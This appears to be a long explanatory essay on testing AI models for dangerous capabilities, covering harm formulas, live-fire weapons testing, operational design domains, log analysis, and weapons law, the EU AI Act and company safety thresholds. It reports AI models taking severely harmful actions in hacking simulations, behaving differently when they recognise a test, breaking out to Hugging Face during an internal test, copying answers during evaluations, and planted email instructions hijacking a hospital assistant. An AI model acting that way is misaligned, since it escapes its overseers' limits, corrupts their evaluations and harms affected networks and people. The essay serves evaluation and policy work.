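A tester who used only the copy of the Hugging Face case would have found nothing wrong with Mythos 5, and one who used only the second simulation would have cleared Mythos 5.1, which took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking exercises. All three simulations gave the models an opportunity and a motive, so it was not obvious in advance which was the most permissive.

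Anthropic's tests before the release of Mythos 5 had never included a cyber exercise that both gave mixed evidence about whether it was real and had no solution within the rules. The company says that building tests that represent a model's behaviour in use is an open research problem. One reason is that models may recognise an evaluation and behave better during it. They can also behave worse. In the hacking simulation, models took severely harmful actions only when they described the situation as fake in some way, so a convincing setting might have produced fewer such actions. An artificial test may therefore understate or overstate a model's propensity for harm, and testers may not know which.

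### Ruling out danger and estimating harm

The right test depends on what the result is for. To rule out a danger, testers should use the conditions most favourable to harm that could realistically occur: weak targets, good tools, a skilled user, plenty of attempts, and none of the filters an attacker could remove. To estimate how much harm a system will do in a particular place, they should reproduce the conditions there, including the defenders and the people who will use the system.

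The first kind of test is limited to reachable conditions because almost any model could do harm if given the password to a power station and a finished plan of attack. Testers should include the password if agents of that kind are likely to get such passwords, and leave it out if an agent could get one only by first taking over the power station. Reachable conditions include retraining by strangers if the model's weights will be public, and the company's own test network if a company runs the model itself.

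Suppose an agent breaks into an undefended copy of a hospital's network in 70% of attempts and into a copy with the hospital's real defences in 5%. A developer deciding whether to publish the agent's weights should focus more on the 70% figure, because some hospitals lack effective defences and attackers can look for those hospitals. The hospital can use the 5% figure to decide whether it needs more security staff this year. If it used the 70% figure, it might spend money on a danger it had already greatly reduced.

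The same distinction applies to the 82% figure from Anthropic's hacking simulation. The company warns against treating it as the rate of harmful actions in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke such actions and nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear limits. The figure is still good evidence that Mythos 5 was not safe to leave unsupervised on a network it could get out of.

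If a model fails at a dangerous task in its planned environment, the result is reassuring only about that environment, and only while the environment stays the same. Failure under permissive conditions is more broadly reassuring, but only if the model performed as well as it could and the testers gave it at least as much help as an attacker would.

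## How to evaluate a capability across stated environments

A developer deciding whether to publish an agent's weights and a hospital deciding whether to hire security staff need different numbers. Testers can get both from the same tests if they describe the environment each result came from and don't average the results too early.

### From a harm to a list of tests

Testers start by naming a specific harm and actor, because "misuse of AI in hacking" is too vague to test. For example, the actor might be a gang of three people with ordinary computing skills and $10,000, who want to steal a hospital's patient records and demand a ransom. Testers can then decide what counts as success, how much help to give the agent and how much computing to pay for. If the worry is an agent that acts without instructions, the actor is the agent itself, and testers also need to measure how often it attempts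 the harm.

They then list the environments the agent could reach and describe each one by its tools, permissions, targets, defences and oversight. The table gives three invented environments for the gang.

| | Small clinic | Large hospital | Hospital's own AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Command line and public hacking software | Command line and public hacking software | The hospital's email and records software |
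| Permissions | None at first | One stolen staff password | Access to patient records |
| Target | An old file server | Records on a separate part of the network | Any record the assistant can open |
| Defences | Antivirus software | A security team on duty day and night | A filter on outgoing email |
| Oversight | None | None | A clerk who approves unusual requests |

To attack through the hospital's own assistant, the gang would hide instructions in an email and hope that the assistant followed them.

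A real list of environments would be longer, so testers choose the most common ones and those where a success would do the most damage. The descriptions should also include other AI agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe as a group. A hospital that runs a booking agent alongside its records assistant therefore needs to test the two together.

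Next, testers run the same model in each environment, with the same budget and number of attempts. Where possible, they should change one feature at a time. If the agent does worse at the hospital than at the clinic, and both the permissions and the defences differ, testers cannot tell from the scores alone which difference mattered. The wartime tests on a replica Heinkel and on real aircraft wings left similar doubt about which differences mattered.

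Finally, testers weigh the results by likelihood and loss, record which environments they left out, and repeat the tests when something changes. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, suggests leaving a safety margin or treating results as valid only for a limited time, because people keep finding better prompts and tools after a model's release.

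### Expected harm and worst case

There are two useful ways to combine the results. Expected harm is an average over environments:

expected harm = Σₑ P(e) × p(M, e) × L(e)

Here P(e) is the share of attempts that take place in environment *e*, p(M, e) is the chance that an attempt with model M succeeds there, and L(e) is the loss if the attempt succeeds. The result is a loss per attempt, which can be multiplied by the number of attempts in a year to get a yearly total. For an agent that acts on its own, P(e) is the share of its tasks in that environment, and p(M, e) is the chance that it attempts the harm multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds.

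The worst case is the largest single product:

worst case = the maximum of p(M, e) × L(e) over all reachable environments *e*

Suppose model A succeeds in 90% of attempts on undefended networks and 5% on defended ones, while model B succeeds in 60% and 30%. If every success causes the same harm and 90% of attempts are on undefended networks, the expected harm per attempt from A is (0.9 × 0.90) + (0.1 × 0.05) = 0.815. The table compares the two models under other assumptions, counting a success on an undefended network as a harm of 1.

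| Assumption | Model A | Model B | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of attempts on undefended networks, equal losses | 0.815 | 0.57 | A |
| 10% of attempts on undefended networks, equal losses | 0.135 | 0.33 | B |
| Attacker chooses the network, equal losses | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |
| Attacker chooses, and a defended network is worth ten times as much | 0.90 | 3.0 | B |

If losses are equal on both kinds of network, model A has the higher average only when more than about 45% of attempts are on undefended networks. If the attacker chooses the target, model B is more harmful when a defended network is worth more than three times as much as an undefended one. A tester who used only undefended networks would rank A as more dangerous and could not discover the cases where B is.

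P(e) is usually the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and it may depend on the model. A gang with model B has more reason to attack defended networks than a gang with model A, so a record of last year's attacks may be a poor guide to P(e) once B is available. Using the worst case avoids this problem because it leaves out P(e), but it gives a rare environment as much weight as a common one, so a single far-fetched entry on the list of reachable environments can decide the result.

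Untested environments can add more to expected harm than all the tested ones combined. Suppose that 5% of attempts are on power companies, where a success does ten times as much harm as on an ordinary network. If nobody tests the model there, those attempts could add anywhere from 0 to 0.5 to the expected harm. For model A, the tested environments add about 0.135 when most networks are defended.

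Testers also tend to overestimate the worst case when they make only a few attempts in each environment. If a model's true success rate is 30% in all of eight environments and testers make ten attempts in each, there is about a 32% chance that they will measure a rate of 60% or more in at least one. Before relying on the highest result, testers should test that environment again and calculate the rate from the new attempts alone.

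### Live-fire tests and the Bradley

In the 1980s American weapons testers argued about whether a test target had to carry everything that would burn in combat. The armed forces often bought vehicles and aircraft with little or no live testing, relying on computer estimates of how well they would survive a hit. In 1984 the Defense Department began a programme to fire Soviet ammunition at American equipment loaded for combat. *Live Fire Testing* (1987), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, distinguishes "full-up" targets, which carry their normal fuel, ammunition and hydraulic fluid, from inert ones, which do not. An inert tank survives more shots, and engineers can trace the damage from one part to the next. But burning fuel and exploding ammunition are the main causes of death and destruction, and testers can only estimate their effects from an inert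 tank.

In one exercise, testers fired at an M-48 tank carrying water in its fuel tanks and dummy ammunition. Each of the three shots they fired at another tank, loaded with real fuel and ammunition, caused an explosion or an uncontrolled fire. A Defense Department research institute treated this as a comparison of the two test methods. GAO objected that the loaded tank was little more than an empty hulk, so the two targets differed in too many ways for a fair comparison.

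The fiercest argument was over the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry. In the first phase of its tests, in 1985, the Army fired ten shots at full-up vehicles, all aimed to miss the ammunition. The testers thought they already knew what hitting it would do, and they did not want to lose vehicles finding out. They also tested only the version that carries five soldiers, although the infantry version carries nine. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) concluded that the test conditions had made the Bradley look less vulnerable, but did not find that the Army had done this on purpose. A test on a target carrying real ammunition can therefore still produce a reassuring result if no shots are aimed at the ammunition.

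The Army then proposed to aim later shots inside an ellipse around the vehicle's apparent centre, where it said 68% of hits would fall. A Defense Department official replied that the correct figure, even on a test range, was 39%. The Army had apparently used the share of a bell curve that lies within one standard deviation of the middle. That share is correct for errors in one direction, but shots can miss both sideways and vertically, which makes the share inside the ellipse 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39%. In combat records for the RPG-7, a shoulder-fired grenade launcher, only 29% of hits were inside it. These figures mattered because designers had been arguing about moving the less vulnerable parts towards the centre of the vehicle.

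Engineers wanted to choose the test shots that would teach them most, since each vehicle was expensive. Their critics wanted shots drawn at random from combat records, so that nobody could bias the result. GAO suggested doing some of each as an interim solution. Testers of AI models could likewise have experts pick some of the target networks and draw the rest at random from networks that criminals have attacked.

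Combat records also have gaps. During the Second World War, the US Eighth Air Force recorded where bullets and shell fragments had struck the B-17 bombers that came back. The areas without holes were dangerous places to be hit, because bombers hit there had not returned. Records of AI incidents may have the opposite gap, because they leave out attacks that the victim never noticed, such as some of the break-ins during Anthropic's tests.

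In 1986, Congress required test targets to carry their fuel and ammunition. Under the current version of the law, in the United States Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a major protected vehicle or weapon system cannot go beyond low-rate production until testers have fired at it the munitions it is likely to meet in combat. The target must carry "all dangerous materials (including all flammables and explosives)" that would normally be on board. Makers of new munitions must also fire them at suitable targets loaded in the same way. The tests must come early enough for engineers to correct a design fault, and an upgrade likely to change the results significantly requires a new test.

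The tests came too late to inform the purchase of most Bradleys. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986), GAO expected the Army to have bought more than 5,000 of the planned 6,882 before it finished the tests.

The early full-up tests found problems that other methods had missed. The Air Force had introduced a hydraulic fluid that was less flammable than the old one in the laboratory, but it seemed to catch fire more often when testers fired at aircraft parts with air flowing over them. In the Bradley, the automatic fire extinguishers went off without a fire in 45% of the shots into the space they protected. Such tests are expensive, though GAO put the cost for the Bradley at under 0.5% of the programme's total. A worse problem is that testers can afford few shots. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987) found that the Army planned to fire too few rounds of some likely weapons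 for the results to be statistically significant.

The law allows a waiver where testing would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical", but the Secretary of Defense must certify this to Congress and explain how else the department will evaluate the system. A National Academies committee agreed that complete tests make no sense for some aircraft. The Air Force, for example, did not plan to fire at a whole, fully loaded F-22 fighter, but according to the National Academies, the aircraft entered full development in 1991 without the waiver it needed. A similar rule for AI would let a developer skip testing in an environment only if it said so publicly and gave a reason.

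The comparison with AI fails in several ways. A Bradley has a standard load of fuel and ammunition, so testers know what "configured for combat" means, but a general-purpose model has no equivalent, and strangers may later connect it to anything. Live-fire testers also assume a hit and measure only what follows. In a GAO example, the chance of engaging a target is 0.4, the chance of then hitting it is 0.7 and the chance that a hit destroys it is 0.5, so the overall chance of destroying it is 0.14. Live-fire tests measure only the 0.5. With an AI agent, the capability being evaluated often includes the earlier steps, such as choosing a target and getting into its network.

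AI testers can restore a simulated network after each attack and run the test a thousand times, while each of the Army's full-up shots may destroy a vehicle worth millions of dollars. But if testers make the test more realistic by giving an agent a real internet connection, it may act against real people, as AISI's agents did. The Army could largely contain the risk from its realistic tests with a fenced range.

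### Operational design domains

Makers of automated vehicles state the environment before they test. SAE International, an engineering society that publishes the standard terms for automated driving, calls the conditions in which a driving feature is meant to work its "operational design domain". These conditions can include the type of road, speed, weather and time of day. A maker might limit a feature to dry motorways in daylight at up to 60 kilometres an hour. It can then test mostly within those limits and near their edges, without having to show that the car can drive itself in a snowstorm. But the car needs to detect when it is about to leave the domain, so that it can hand control to a driver or stop safely.

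A company that runs an AI agent for a narrow job can do much the same. The hospital could allow its assistant to read the appointments calendar and send email to staff, and have separate software stop it when a request falls outside those limits. Testers would then concentrate on requests near the limits, such as an email to a doctor who has just left the hospital. The hospital could later widen the limits in small steps. Reid and colleagues recommend staged testing like this, in which the system's exposure to possible harm grows only as evidence accumulates.

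The method depends on the system staying inside its domain. A car can detect rain with a sensor, but an assistant may have no way to tell whether an ordinary-looking request comes from a criminal. Attackers also look for the requests that an assistant handles badly, a problem that cars don't have with snow. Some models can break out of their limits, as OpenAI's did when they reached Hugging Face, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can use it outside the domain its developer intended. An operational design domain is therefore a good way to describe a system that one organisation controls, but a poor way to limit what testers consider before a model's release.

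### Three kinds of assessment in the AI industry

The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment that AI companies use, which differ in how much of the environment they include.

In a relative assessment, testers compare a new model with an older one that the company has already judged safe. If the new model scores lower on biology benchmarks, for example, the company may conclude that it poses no more danger. This is quick and cheap, and sensible for a model that is clearly weaker all round. But it assumes that the ranking would be the same in other environments. If a company had already released model A from the earlier example, and tested model B only on undefended networks, B would look safer because its success rate there is 60% and A's is 90%. The company would miss that B is six times as likely as A to succeed against a defended network.

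A bottleneck assessment tests a single skill that experts think an attacker would need and usually lack. For a novice trying to make a biological weapon, this might be laboratory technique. If the project requires a step that depends on this skill, novices can't finish the project more often than they complete that step. For example, if they complete it 2% of the time with the model's help, they can finish the whole project at most 2% of the time.

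Experts may be wrong about which step is necessary, though. The Forum gives the example of a model that can't think up new biological threats but helps in some other way that nobody tested. Attackers can also combine models. Suppose one model succeeds 90% of the time at planning an attack and 5% at carrying it out, while another has the reverse rates. If the two steps are independent, either model alone succeeds 4.5% of the time, but using the first to plan and the second to carry out the plan succeeds 81% of the time. A tester who assessed each model separately would find a bottleneck in both.

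In a threat simulation, testers act out a large part of the harmful project from start to finish. They may compare novices with and without the model, as in the eight-week laboratory trial, or have an agent attack a test network without human help. Threat simulation comes closest to measuring p(M, e) directly, but the organisers supply much that a real attacker would have to find alone. These trials are also expensive, so the Forum suggests running them periodically to measure the overall danger, rather than for every new model.

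Estimating harm from the result requires numbers from outside the trial, such as how many people might attempt the project. Suppose that 10,000 people could try, one in a thousand of them does so each year, and the model raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. Ten attempts a year would then lead to an extra 0.02 successes, or one every 50 years on average. If a success would kill thousands of people, this is a serious risk, even though most trials would be too small to detect a change from 0.1% to 0.3%. The estimate also depends on the figure of one in a thousand, which is a guess. The Forum says that there is no agreed method for making such estimates and that they involve deep uncertainty.

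The Forum recommends estimating p in either formula by testing what the relevant actor could get from the model. For the same model, p can therefore differ between a state and an amateur, even on the same network.

### Threat models for particular regions

The same attack can cause much greater loss in one country than in another. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* that researchers design and check most safety evaluations in Western settings, while companies and governments across Africa are adopting the same models. They explain how severe harm could arise through hazard, vulnerability and exposure, using these terms much as disaster planners do. A model may be the same hazard in Nairobi and in London, but the infrastructure around it differs. For instance, where one mobile network carries payments, medical messages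 and power-company data, an attack on that network could stop all three.

Ireri and colleagues also measure loss differently from AI companies. They count harm as critical if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs 5% of a country's GDP, which would be $1 billion for a country with a GDP of $20 billion. They note that Anthropic and OpenAI define catastrophic or severe economic damage in hundreds of billions of dollars. By that measure, destroying the $20 billion country's entire annual output would not count unless it also killed or injured enough people. A tester who entered L(e) in dollars would give countries with small economies very little weight.

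They suggest that testers look for the dangerous routes by checking how often similar events have happened, questioning experts in a structured way, writing scenarios, or tracing how a system's controls could fail. Ireri and colleagues think the unfamiliar conditions of African settings are more likely to expose faults that models have everywhere than to produce entirely new kinds of misbehaviour. If so, testers elsewhere would benefit too.

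The paper's argument is persuasive about exposure and loss, which plainly differ between countries. It is less certain how much p(M, e) changes between regions, because the paper proposes a framework for testing this but reports no results. Running one model against copies of a Kenyan and a British hospital network would be a good test.

### Checking what a score measured

A score may be wrong even for the environment where testers obtained it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers should read the logs, the step-by-step records of what an agent received, did and produced. The paper collects cases where the score alone was misleading. Some hacking agents found the hidden text for their exercises in online blogs, which made them look better at hacking than they were. On some benchmarks, errors in using tools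 accounted for half or more of the failures, which made agents look less capable than they were.

Reading the logs can change an estimate. In an invented example, an agent breaks into a test network in six of ten attempts. A reviewer finds from the logs that the agent copied the answer from a website in two of the successes, and that its main tool was broken in three of the four failures. Excluding those five attempts leaves four successes and one failure, so the success rate is 80% rather than 60%, though it is now based on only five attempts.

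Whether to discard an attempt depends on the environment the test is supposed to represent. If real attackers could find a working attack on a public website, an agent that finds one there has succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues similarly argue that a tight limit on computing spoils a test of what an agent can do in general, but belongs in a test of what it can do on a fixed budget.

Kirgis and colleagues tried their method on a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. One of its measures counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts, which makes it sensitive to small faults. An agent with a 90% chance of succeeding in each attempt has only a 59% chance of succeeding in all five. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused this measure to understate the performance of leading agents by nearly 50%.

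Logs can also show harm that a score doesn't reflect. An agent scores zero whether it fails because of a typing mistake in its code or by deleting a whole branch of a company's software. In other logs, agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. For such rare and serious actions, Kirgis and colleagues recommend a search that misses as few cases as possible, even if it produces many false alarms, because people can check a handful of suspected deletions by hand but can't check any that the search missed.

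## What weapons law, AI law and company safety policies attach limits to

A rule meant to prevent harm can limit a thing, how people use it, or where they use it. A country could ban drain cleaner above a certain strength, ban pouring it into rivers, or keep it out of schools. The rules for incendiary bullets and AI models mix these approaches. The choice of approach affects how well a rule fits the harm and how easily an inspector can tell whether someone has broken it.

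### The 400-gram rule

The first international ban on incendiary bullets followed a change in the targets on which a bullet would explode. According to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, the Russian military invented a bullet in 1863 that exploded when it hit something hard, mainly to blow up ammunition wagons. In 1867 a new version also exploded when it hit something soft, including people. Russia then called an international meeting in St Petersburg. The governments that signed its declaration of December 1868 promised not to use, in wars with each other, any projectile under 400 grams that was explosive or carried a detonating or inflammable substance.

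The *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* states that an army needs only to disable enemy soldiers, so it should not use weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable". This reasoning is about wounded people, but the ban depends on a projectile's weight and contents and has no exception for wagons or balloons. A British .303-inch bullet weighed roughly 11 grams, so the ban covered Buckingham, Brock and Pomeroy bullets even when pilots fired them at hydrogen. A 450-gram explosive shell was too heavy to be covered, even when fired at soldiers.

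Gun designers worked around the weight limit. Dinger's Aviation Pages, an enthusiast's website, describes a Boer War gun whose makers chose a 450-gram shell to stay just outside the ban. Before the First World War the British designed an aeroplane around a gun with a 454-gram shell for the same reason. Germany ignored the limit during the war and used an aircraft gun with a 123-gram explosive shell, and by the late 1930s the other powers were ignoring it too.

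Whether the declaration applied also depended on who was fighting. It stopped binding the parties to a war as soon as a country that had not signed joined either side. The United States never signed, so the declaration had lapsed under its own terms by April 1917 at the latest, when the Americans entered the First World War.

### Captured airmen and their ammunition

In October 1916 Germany was reportedly about to court-martial two British naval airmen because their captors had found tracer bullets on them. A Reuters report in Papers Past's *Aerial Doings* adds that Britain protested through the American embassy, noting that a Zeppelin brought down in Essex had also carried tracers. In Hansard's *Tracer bullets* (1916), David Lloyd George, the war secretary, told an MP who asked about the case that captured airmen had probably carried tracers for range finding, that a German airship brought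 down in Britain had carried explosive bullets, and that the Army Council had no official information about any trials. The captors could easily prove that the men had tracers, but could not tell from the bullets what the men had fired at.

In a Great War Forum thread started by joseph (2005), one contributor claimed that Buckingham bullets were illegal for general use, and that British pilots who had them carried a letter from their commanding officer stating that they were going to attack balloons or airships. Dinger's Aviation Pages, citing a book by the historian Norman Franks, claims that the Allies considered it unlawful to fire such ammunition at aeroplanes, troops or the crew compartments of airships.

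The story is plausible, since Williams mentions British doubts about whether the bullets were legal. But the contributor gave no source for the letter, and the claim about lawful targets doesn't show that pilots carried such a letter. Another contributor to the thread started by joseph listed the standard issue for British squadrons in France in 1918, which included 250 Buckingham bullets per gun. If the list is right, the ammunition had become routine by then, though pilots may still have saved it for balloons.

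Even a genuine letter would have shown only what a pilot had orders to attack. If he met an enemy aeroplane on the way to a balloon, he would have had the same bullets in his gun and probably no witness.

### Rules that mention the target

Lawyers from several countries met at The Hague in 1922 and 1923 to draft rules for air warfare. Article 18, in ICRC's *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923), would have allowed incendiary and explosive tracer bullets "by or against an aircraft", even for countries that had signed the 1868 ban. It would have let a pilot fire them at infantry, whose suffering was the reason for that ban, as well as at airships. The only use it left out was fire from the ground at other targets on the ground. Governments never adopted the rules in binding form, although lagen.nu (1923) quotes a legal textbook that calls them an authoritative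 attempt to state the law.

The law on expanding bullets, which spread out inside the body, depends more on the setting. An 1899 declaration bans them in war, but police forces commonly use them, according to Finabel (2026), a European military cooperation body. One reason is that they are less likely to pass through a suspect and hit a bystander. The wound is just as bad in either setting, but a police officer in a crowded street has more bystanders nearby.

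Protocol III, a 1980 agreement on incendiary weapons, combines a definition based on design with limits based on place. The text on the Dutch government's website (Overheid.nl, 1987) covers weapons "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people. It excludes tracers with incidental incendiary effects, as well as armour-piercing and similar munitions with an added incendiary effect designed for use against military targets rather than to burn people. A Buckingham bullet would probably count as an incendiary weapon because its purpose was to set airships alight, while an armour-piercing incendiary bullet probably would not, even if it started the same fire in the same fuel tank.

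The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Incendiary Weapons* (University of Oslo, 1980) restricts where armed forces can use the weapons it covers, but doesn't ban them. The rules are stricter for weapons dropped from the air. An army may fire an incendiary weapon from the ground at a military target in a populated area only if the target is clearly separate from the civilians and the army takes all feasible precautions. Incendiary attacks on forests are unlawful unless the enemy is using the trees for cover or the forest is itself a military target.

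Human Rights Watch's *Assessing the Problem* (2021) objects to the weaker limits on ground-launched weapons and to the definition of incendiary weapons, which leaves out white phosphorus shells if their main purpose is to make smoke, even though they can burn people terribly. To cover such shells, Human Rights Watch (2011) had proposed defining incendiary weapons by their effects. That definition would fit the harm better and make it harder for a manufacturer to escape the rules by calling its product a smoke shell. But effects depend on the target, so the definition would still have to specify which effects count, and on whom.

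### Intended use and training compute in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts most AI systems by their intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider of a program that tidies up meeting notes has few duties under the Act. If the provider sells the same program to rank job applicants, or to decide which emergency patients a hospital treats first, the program will usually be "high-risk". The provider must then manage the risks of the intended use and of any misuse it could reasonably foresee. A customer who turns a general-purpose system into a tool for ranking applicants takes on the provider's duties.

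A few of the Act's bans depend on where AI is used. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop may be able to use the same software on its customers if it follows the rules for high-risk systems.

The Act treats general-purpose models differently because a model that can do almost anything can't be sorted by purpose. It classes a model as posing "systemic risk" if the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

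A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens in its training data. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the limit. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the limit.

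Developers can estimate this number before training begins, when there is no model to test. But it doesn't account for what people add to the model afterwards. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 100% with another, though its training compute was the same. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and connecting the model to hacking tools uses no training compute.

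The Act also gives some weight to exposure. The Commission can designate a model below the compute limit as a systemic risk, and one of the criteria is how widely people use it. The Act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the market. The developer of a model above the compute limit can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

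### Tools, release and vulnerability in the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, describes how developers can meet their duties under the Act. It is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk, and an appendix lists what can make such a model dangerous. Besides capabilities and propensities, the list includes:

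- access to tools, other AI systems and critical infrastructure
- the way the developer releases and distributes the model
- the amount of human oversight and the number of users
- the balance between attackers and defenders
- the vulnerability of particular people or groups

In disaster planners' terms, the list covers exposure and vulnerability as well as hazard. But developers must define their risk tiers by capabilities, and may add propensities or risk estimates. A plan to publish a model's weights might therefore leave its tier unchanged while greatly increasing the risk the developer estimates.

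The chapter also requires developers to test a model with tools and scaffolding like those they expect people to use with it, and to draw out at least as much of its capability as realistic attackers could. A company that tested a model only in a chat window and then sold it as an agent with a command line would not meet this standard. But the chapter doesn't set how much weight each factor gets, so two developers could reach different conclusions about the same release and both comply.

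### Company thresholds

The largest American developers also have their own policies. These usually describe their thresholds as capabilities, but many thresholds specify a user, a target or a result. The table gives one example from each policy and the date of the version used.

| Policy | Example of a threshold | What it assumes about the setting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | The model can automate whole cyberattacks | The targets are reasonably hardened |
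| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | The model gives attackers enough help to add severe expected harm | Chosen scenarios specify the attackers and their resources |
| Meta's Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | The model can break into a company network from start to finish | The network has up-to-date software and strong protection |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | The model could carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | People rely heavily on the model and give it access to sensitive assets |

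Meta's policy was the most explicit about outcomes. Meta started with catastrophes it wanted to prevent, identified scenarios that could lead to them, and then assessed how much a model would contribute. It would not release a model that would significantly help bring about such a scenario. It would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled one if nothing could reduce the risk in the planned deployment. The same capability could therefore lead to a different decision in a different deployment.

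Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", but the expected harm a model adds also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and what they could already do. Anthropic's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is closer to a test of capability alone, since it concerns whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training. Its sabotage threshold depends much more on the setting. A model that nobody relies on and that has no access to sensitive systems would not meet it, however skilled.

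A threshold is more informative when it specifies the target, provided that testers use a matching one. Success on The Last Ones, AISI's undefended range, would not show that a model had reached Meta's threshold. Zero Energy is a closer match because it has stronger security controls, but no security team was watching it. A developer could treat the threshold as unmet for that reason, or act anyway because all twelve attempts succeeded. Acting is safer, since many real networks have nobody watching them either.

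OpenAI's biological threshold fixes a different part of the environment by comparing a novice who has the model with a novice who has the tools available in 2021. A comparison with the newest rival model could hide a gradual rise in danger. If five successive models each improved a novice's chance of success by two percentage points, the fifth would add only two points compared with its predecessor but ten compared with the original tools. The fixed comparison is better for tracking the total danger, but a developer also needs the comparison with its rivals to judge what one more release would add. OpenAI's policy allows for the second comparison, because the company may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

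OpenAI's policy can also apply again after release if a significant change in deployment, such as publishing the weights or letting customers retrain the model, makes the earlier assessment unreliable.

### Models in use inside the company

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a rule covering only public releases would have applied too late. The EU's rules for general-purpose models mostly apply once a developer puts a model on the market. The Act's introduction suggests an exception for a developer's own model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But signatories to the Code of Practice must run lighter evaluations during development, at points they define using measures such as computing used, number of users or new affordances.

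California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, directly addresses developers' internal use of their models. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from their own use of a model, including the risk that it gets around human oversight, and regularly send the state summaries of these assessments. Compute and revenue thresholds determine which developers must assess how their use of a model could cause harm.

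Company policies also cover some internal use. OpenAI's policy covers important agents that only its staff can use, and requires safeguards during development for models at its highest level, "Critical". The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's policy extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that accelerates research, which either observed or expected acceleration can meet. In its amended securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. The threshold describes an outcome that depends on the company as well as the model, so a university with the same model and far fewer chips would probably see less acceleration.

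### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals on advanced AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer. They would therefore limit models themselves, as well as some of what happens when people use them.

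Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would put the main decision before release by requiring developers to get approval for advanced models. This would give the government the most control while the developer can still withhold the model. But evaluators would have to predict which tools the model would be used with after release, and against which targets, and the approval could soon be out of date.

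The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, covers more of a model's life. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and could examine models before public release. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give them a reason to monitor models in use. Most of the measures would not start for 18 months, long enough for several generations of models to appear.

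Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also provides for evaluations and a power to block models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. The Act's effect would depend largely on how the regulator judged the results, including whether it treated success on an undefended network as enough to block a model.

### What an inspector can check

An inspector could check the 1868 weight limit in a minute by weighing a captured bullet. Training compute takes more work to check, but a regulator can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, without knowing who will use the model or why. If 20,000 chips each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 30 days, the total is about 2 × 10²⁵, twice the EU's limit.

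Enforcing limits on use requires monitoring, which produces false alarms. Suppose a company handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are part of an attack. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 10,000 harmless requests along with 90 harmful ones. The company then has to read many private conversations, block honest customers or let some attacks through. A hospital that monitors one assistant with a narrow job has a much easier task, because it knows which requests are normal.

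The advantage of limiting use is that restrictions can apply only to uses that risk harm. The EU can regulate software when it is used to rank job applicants and leave the same software unregulated when it is used to tidy up notes. By contrast, the 400-gram rule, which set its limit by weight, did not distinguish bullets fired to ignite hydrogen from bullets fired at soldiers, and it permitted heavier shells that injured people more severely.

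It is a sensible compromise to measure the thing itself to decide who must undergo a closer assessment. If the EU's compute limit catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary work but can still release it. Missing a dangerous model that took less computing to train is a more serious mistake, and it becomes more likely as training methods improve. The Commission can designate such a model only after noticing the danger.

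The compromise also assumes that someone can act on the assessment's results. Once a model's weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw the model or monitor its use, so changes to the model itself matter more, such as Moonshot's cuts to Kimi's hacking abilities.
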